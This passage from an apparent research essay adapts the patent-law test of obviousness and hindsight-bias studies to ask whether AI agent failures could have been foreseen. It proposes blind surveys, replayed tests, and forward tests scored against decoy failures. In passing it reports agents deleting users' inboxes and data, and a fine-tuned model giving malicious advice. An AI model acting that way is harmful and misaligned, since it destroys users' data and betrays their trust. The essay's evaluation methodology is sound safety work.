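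Patent courts have far more practice at this than AI researchers. An inventor cannot get an American patent on something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the filing date. As the law professor Gregory Mandel explains in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, a court first establishes what the prior art contained (such as earlier patents and publications), how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary worker in the field was. The court decides whether the step from the prior art to the invention was obvious only after it has established these facts. In inter partes review, one way of challenging a patent, the challenger may rely only on patents and printed publications.

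Many inventions combine known parts, so finding each part in an old document does little to show that the combination was obvious. The appeals court for patents used to require some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the documents. The Supreme Court relaxed this rule in 2007, in a case about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic throttle (Mandel 2008, *The Non-Obvious Problem*). The suggestion no longer has to appear explicitly in a publication, but there must still have been "an apparent reason to combine" the parts.

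A critic of the App Store run should meet the same standard. The critic can easily find one old document in which a language model invents facts and another in which an agent fills in forms, but also needs to explain why a tester in early 2026 would have put the two together and checked the phone field.

Courts may also consider whether other people had tried and failed. Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious After All*, describe an 1897 ruling that upheld a patent on an improvement to the sewing machine. The improvement looked very simple by then, but the trade's many skilled mechanics had gone 20 years without thinking of it. For an agent failure, the equivalent evidence would be that other teams had tested similar agents and missed the fault. This evidence is hard to collect because a team that found nothing rarely publishes that result.

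The main flaw of a record search is that the searcher already knows what to look for. Someone who has read about Yue's inbox will search for "compaction" and find the blog post from December 2025, but a user setting up OpenClaw in January had no reason to search for it. Researchers can measure part of this problem by searching equally hard for warnings about plausible failures that never happened. If they find warnings for nine of ten real failures and eight of ten invented ones, the record contained warnings about most plausible failures and would have given a tester little help to choose what to test.

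### Asking people who do not know the outcome

In a blind survey, people with the skills of an ordinary team read a description of the agent, its tools and its task as they stood before the trial. They write down the failures they would test for, in order of priority. Then they rate a shuffled list of the real failures and plausible ones that did not occur.

Researchers did something similar before publishing their 2025 work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. The team had trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes that it didn't disclose, and the model began giving malicious advice and praising Nazis. They asked other researchers to rate a list of possible results that mixed the real ones with plausible alternatives. Owain Evans, one of the team, recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent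 misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that people did not expect the real result. Evans called it "a little survey" and gave no figures, so we can't tell how strong the evidence is. Still, the survey took little effort, and it provides some evidence that the result wasn't obvious beforehand.

The same episode shows that a survey can underrate laboratory testing, because people can discover a failure that they would never have put on a list. The team found this type of behaviour in a laboratory, although nobody had predicted it as far as they knew, according to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of the study.

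Surveys can also measure how much the outcome distorts people's judgement, if a second group gets the same description with the outcome added. Mandel (2006) did this for inventions in *Patently Non-Obvious*. Mock jurors read about a technical problem and the prior art, and some of them also read one more sentence revealing the invention. One problem was how to teach baseball pitches without a personal coach, and the solution was a ball with the finger positions marked on it. Across two identical studies, 34% of those who had not seen the solution expected it to be obvious, against 71% of those who had. For a fishing lure with salt in the plastic, the figures were 23% and 54%. (Lunney and Johnson give the second figure as 59%.)

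According to a blog's summary of the study *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), telling jurors about hindsight bias and asking them to avoid it did not help, and people who had seen the invention and called it obvious were more confident than those who judged without having seen it.

Lunney and Johnson doubt that Mandel's experiments prove a bias. Mandel asked one group whether *a* solution would be obvious and the other whether *this* solution was obvious, and those are different questions. The jurors also had about a page of information, so they may have treated the solution as a clue to how hard the problem was. Lunney and Johnson ran their own version with students, using the problem of designing a cheap toothbrush that cleans between the teeth as well as floss does and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush does.

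| What the students saw | Share who called the solution obvious |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 48% |
| The problem and the real solution | 70% |
| The problem and four solutions, one of them real | 38% |
| The same four solutions, after writing down an idea of their own | 58% |

Knowing the solution raised the figure by 22 points, but this effect disappeared when the real solution was shown alongside three that nobody had ever developed. The order may also have mattered, because the real solution always came second. Among students who saw four solutions without first writing their own, 90% called the top one obvious and 6% the bottom one. The share for the bottom one rose to 48% among students who had first written down an idea of their own. These two groups had only 50 students each, so the percentages are rough.

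These results suggest that researchers surveying people about agents should ask every group the same question, mix in failures that didn't happen, and shuffle the list for each person. Respondents should also work on the problem before rating anything. Lunney and Johnson think people without technical skill overestimate how hard a problem is, and that seeing the solution may correct for this. A survey of people who have never tested an agent could therefore make failures look less foreseeable than they were.

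A survey's main flaw is that it covers only part of P(found). It can estimate how many people would have thought of a situation and prioritized it, but not whether the agent would have failed in the test or whether the tester would have noticed.

### Replaying the test on a fixed budget

Lunney and Johnson also point out that a gap between two groups doesn't reveal which group is nearer the truth. For an agent failure, researchers can get closer to the truth by having people run the tests. In a replay, testers who have not heard of the failure receive the original model, software and instructions, along with the documents that a team could have read at the time. They get a fixed amount of time and money, test the agent however they like, and file everything they find. (OpenAI's Deployment Simulation replays users' conversations. This design replays the position of the testers.)

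The share of teams that find the failure is a direct estimate of P(found), with all four chances included. A precise estimate requires many teams. If four out of ten find the failure, the estimate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. With 16 out of 40, it still runs from 25% to 57%.

The result can depend on each team's budget. Mandel notes that patent courts have never settled how much time and money the person of ordinary skill should have. An invention that nobody would think of on the spot might be obvious to someone with a year and millions of dollars. For agents, researchers can base the budget on what similar teams spent. A replay of the App Store run, for example, could give each team the eight hours and $50 that Kapoor and colleagues spent on preparation.

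The researchers also have to choose the testers without considering who eventually found the fault. Mandel criticises a 2007 appeals court ruling on an antibiotic treatment for ear infections. The court decided that the person of ordinary skill was a specialist, partly because a general practitioner could not have developed the treatment. By that reasoning almost any invention is obvious, because the person of ordinary skill is chosen for being able to make it. A critic who treats the twenty researchers behind *Agents of Chaos* as an ordinary team makes the same mistake.

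Releasing the information in stages makes a replay more informative. Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* describes sequential unmasking, a procedure proposed by Lord Justice Arnold. Expert witnesses first answer questions about general knowledge in the field, then see the prior art and say which steps it makes obvious, and only then see the patent. Testers could likewise write down their plans after reading a short description of the agent, revise them after seeing the full set-up, and then start testing. If most teams think of the right test only after exploring the set-up, a survey would have missed those teams.

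This design's main flaw is that the invitation tells the testers something probably went wrong. Lunney and Johnson remark that knowing a solution exists is often half the battle. Researchers can reduce the problem by including set-ups from field trials that went smoothly and telling the teams they have done so. They also have to copy the whole set-up, leaving in gaps such as Ash's missing delete button without drawing attention to them.

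### Older AI models as testers

By late 2026, it is hard to find experienced testers who have never heard of the Replit deletion or Yue's inbox. Using older AI models might avoid this problem. Training data that ends in mid-2025 cannot include reports of an email deletion in February 2026. Researchers could give such a model the description of the toy inbox, ask which tests to run before connecting the real one, and repeat the question hundreds of times. With the right tools, the model could also run the tests.

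Leaked information can spoil such a study in several ways. The stated cut-off date may be wrong because the developer added newer material in a later round of training. A model that can search the web can find the incident report, and even a search limited to old pages may return one that was recently updated. The person who writes the prompt is a less obvious source. Someone who knows about the inbox may mention its size or the instruction to wait, details they would otherwise have left out. It is safer to use the instructions and documents exactly as they stood before the incident, or to have someone who doesn't know the outcome write the description.

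Researchers can check for leaks by asking a model about many failures with different dates, mixed with invented ones. Suppose the model picks out 90% of the real failures from the months before its training cut-off but only 55% of those from the months after it, where guessing would give 50%. The model was probably remembering the earlier failures, and the 55% measures its foresight. If performance instead falls several months after the stated cut-off, the true cut-off is probably later than the developer said.

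Even without leaks, an old model is an imperfect substitute for an ordinary team. If it finds the failure on a small budget, that is good evidence that people could have found it too. If it misses the failure, it may be a worse tester than a competent engineer, or it may share the blind spots of the agent it is testing, as the two agents in Anthropic's shop did when they ran on the same model.

### Filing findings before the field trial

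A forward test avoids most of these problems because the outcome doesn't exist yet. The laboratory team tests the agent and files a list of failures before the field trial begins. Each entry describes the situation, what the agent did, how often it did it, and what the test cost. A third party holds the list, and the people running the field trial don't see it, since they might otherwise look harder for the failures on it. When the trial ends, they list the failures that occurred, in the same format, and independent judges compare the two lists.

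Software engineering offers a partial precedent. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures of five large systems that store or process data across many computers. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they cut off most or all users or lost most of their data. The researchers concluded that simple tests of error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures, and found that a short automated test could reproduce 77% of all 198.

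So far this evidence is much like what critics of AI developers offer, because the researchers knew about every failure before deciding that a simple test would have found it. But they also turned the most basic mistakes into three rules, such as flagging any error handler that does nothing, and built a program, Aspirator, to check code against them. Aspirator would have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems it could read, but this isn't evidence of foresight because the rules came from those failures. Yuan and colleagues then ran it on the current versions of nine systems, without knowing what it would find.

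Aspirator took less than 15 seconds per system on a laptop. It found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, and raised 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 problems to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. Most of these systems already used a standard checker with more than 400 rules. This is strong evidence that a very quick test could have found faults that experienced teams had missed.

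The study by Yuan and colleagues falls short of a full forward test because nobody waited to see which bugs would cause failures for users. Yuan and colleagues also needed a large collection of field failures to learn which rules to write. And agents are less predictable than the software in the study, where 74% of the failures were certain to recur if the same events happened in the same order.

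The main drawback of a forward test is that it needs a field trial with the known faults still present. That is acceptable if the agent orders too many napkins, but a developer can't responsibly leave an agent free to delete customers' data. The developer could fix the dangerous faults and run the unfixed version in a copy of the field setting, though this would be less realistic. A forward test also takes months, and its result applies to one agent and one laboratory team. It can show how well laboratory testing works in general, but not whether somebody should have foreseen the tungsten cubes.

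### Scoring a forward test

Suppose a laboratory team files a list of 20 failures before an agent runs an online bookshop for a month. (All figures here are invented.) The field trial then produces 12 failures, and the judges find that 8 of them match an entry on the list. The catch rate is 8/12, or 67%, but with only 12 field failures the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 35% to 90%.

The overlap between the lists also gives an estimate of how many failures there are altogether. Biologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. If the laboratory found two thirds of the failures in the field trial, it probably found about two thirds of all failures, and 20 is two thirds of 30. In general,

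estimated total = laboratory failures × field failures / matches = 20 × 12 / 8 = 30

The two lists contain 24 different failures between them, so about six remain that neither the laboratory nor the field trial has found.

This estimate assumes that both teams are searching the same set of failures, so the agent, its software and its task must not change between the laboratory and the shop. It also assumes that the judges have matched the failures correctly, and that a failure found in the laboratory is no more or less likely to turn up in the field than one the laboratory missed. The last assumption would hold if every failure had the same chance of appearing in the field trial, but some failures are easier to find than others in both places.

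When that happens, the estimate is too low. For example, an agent might have 50 failures, ten of them so common that both teams find them all. If each team also finds four of the other 40 at random, each list has 14 entries, the average overlap is 10.4, and the formula gives a total of about 19. The teams would think they had found nearly everything when they had missed more than 30 failures. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate of 30 for the bookshop as a minimum, unless the laboratory deliberately looked for failures that a field trial was unlikely to reveal.

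### Matching against failures that never happened

The catch rate also depends on how loosely the laboratory team words its list. An entry such as "the agent gives customers false information" would match a field failure in which the agent says an ordinary book is signed, but it would also match almost any other false statement.

The researchers write 12 plausible failures that did not happen in the shop and shuffle them with the 12 real ones. Judges who don't know which are real try to match all 24 to the laboratory's list. Suppose they match 8 of the real failures and 5 of the invented ones. The list then matches 42% of the failures that never happened, so much of its apparent success may come from loose wording.

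It would be too harsh to subtract five from eight and credit the laboratory with only three catches, because a failure that the laboratory really found doesn't need a lucky match. Let *x* be the share of field failures that the laboratory really found, and suppose that the others match by luck as often as the decoys do. Then

8/12 = x + (1 − x) × 5/12

which gives x = 3/7, or 43%. That is about five of the 12 field failures instead of eight.

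The correction works only if the decoys are as easy to match as the real failures. Whoever writes the decoys should know the bookshop and the agent but should not have seen the laboratory's list. Failures from other shops are a good source. The researchers also need to read the matched decoys, because the laboratory may have seen the agent do exactly what a decoy describes. In that case the match is precise, and the failure may just not have occurred during the month.

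### False alarms and cost

Twelve of the laboratory's 20 predictions match no failure in the field, but they count as false alarms only if the agent met the situation, as it did in the failed attacks in *Agents of Chaos*. Suppose the shop's logs show that seven of the 12 situations arose without a failure and five never arose. The field trial then tested 15 predictions, of which seven, or 47%, were false alarms. How often each situation arose also matters. If the agent failed in one laboratory run out of ten and met the situation only twice in the shop, it had an 81% chance of avoiding failure both times, so its success there is only weak evidence against the prediction.

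Suppose the laboratory work, including the tests that found nothing, cost $12,000 and the field trial cost $30,000. The table shows how much the decoys change the comparison.

| Measure | Counting all 8 matches | After the decoy correction |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 67% | 43% |
| Estimated total number of failures | 30 | 47 |
| Laboratory cost per match | $1,500 | about $2,300 |
| Field cost per failure that only the field found | $7,500 | about $4,400 |

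A critic who accepts all eight matches can say that the field trial cost $7,500 for each failure the laboratory had missed. After the correction, the field trial looks like much better value. Neither column accounts for severity. If the laboratory caught only clumsy emails and the field trial revealed that the agent was charging customers twice, the developer might gladly have paid the $30,000 for that finding alone.

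### Failures that never reach the field

These calculations all assume that the developer did not change the agent between the laboratory tests and the field trial. A sensible developer would have fixed the failures the tests found. If the bookshop's developer had fixed all 20 before opening, the eight that matched failures in the field would not have happened. The field trial would have shown only the other four, and the catch rate would have been zero, even though the tests would have been just as good and would have helped customers more.

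Counting only field failures understates the value of laboratory testing, and the error grows as developers get better at fixing the faults that tests find. The failures at Anthropic's shop, Replit and matplotlib became known because they reached the field. If OpenAI prevented a disaster for some customer by making its Operator agent ask before acting, there would be no incident to report.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the same skew in their own study, which could not reveal the many errors that the software had caught and handled correctly. They also tried to exclude failures that developers had found during testing, by dropping any report filed by the same person who was assigned to fix the problem. This made sense for a study of what goes wrong for users, but it means that their sample can't show how much the developers' own tests had prevented.

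To correct for this, a researcher needs the developer's list of faults found and fixed before release. Adding every fault on the list to the laboratory's score would give it too much credit, because some would never have affected a real user. In the bookshop, only eight of the laboratory's 20 failures occurred in the field trial, or five after the decoy correction. A fairer method is to run the unfixed version of the agent on a copy of the same month's work and count how many of the listed faults appear. Few outsiders can do this, because they would need both the old version and the field logs.

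Publicity is a second source of selection bias. Yuan and colleagues drew their 198 failures at random from 17,216 reports, while agent failures usually become known because they are frightening or funny. Strange failures are more likely to make the news than dull ones and are probably harder to foresee, so a collection of famous cases may make laboratory tests look worse than they are. To estimate fairly what share of failures tests would catch, researchers should sample failures at random from a complete log, such as one company's support tickets, and set the sampling rules before reading any entries.
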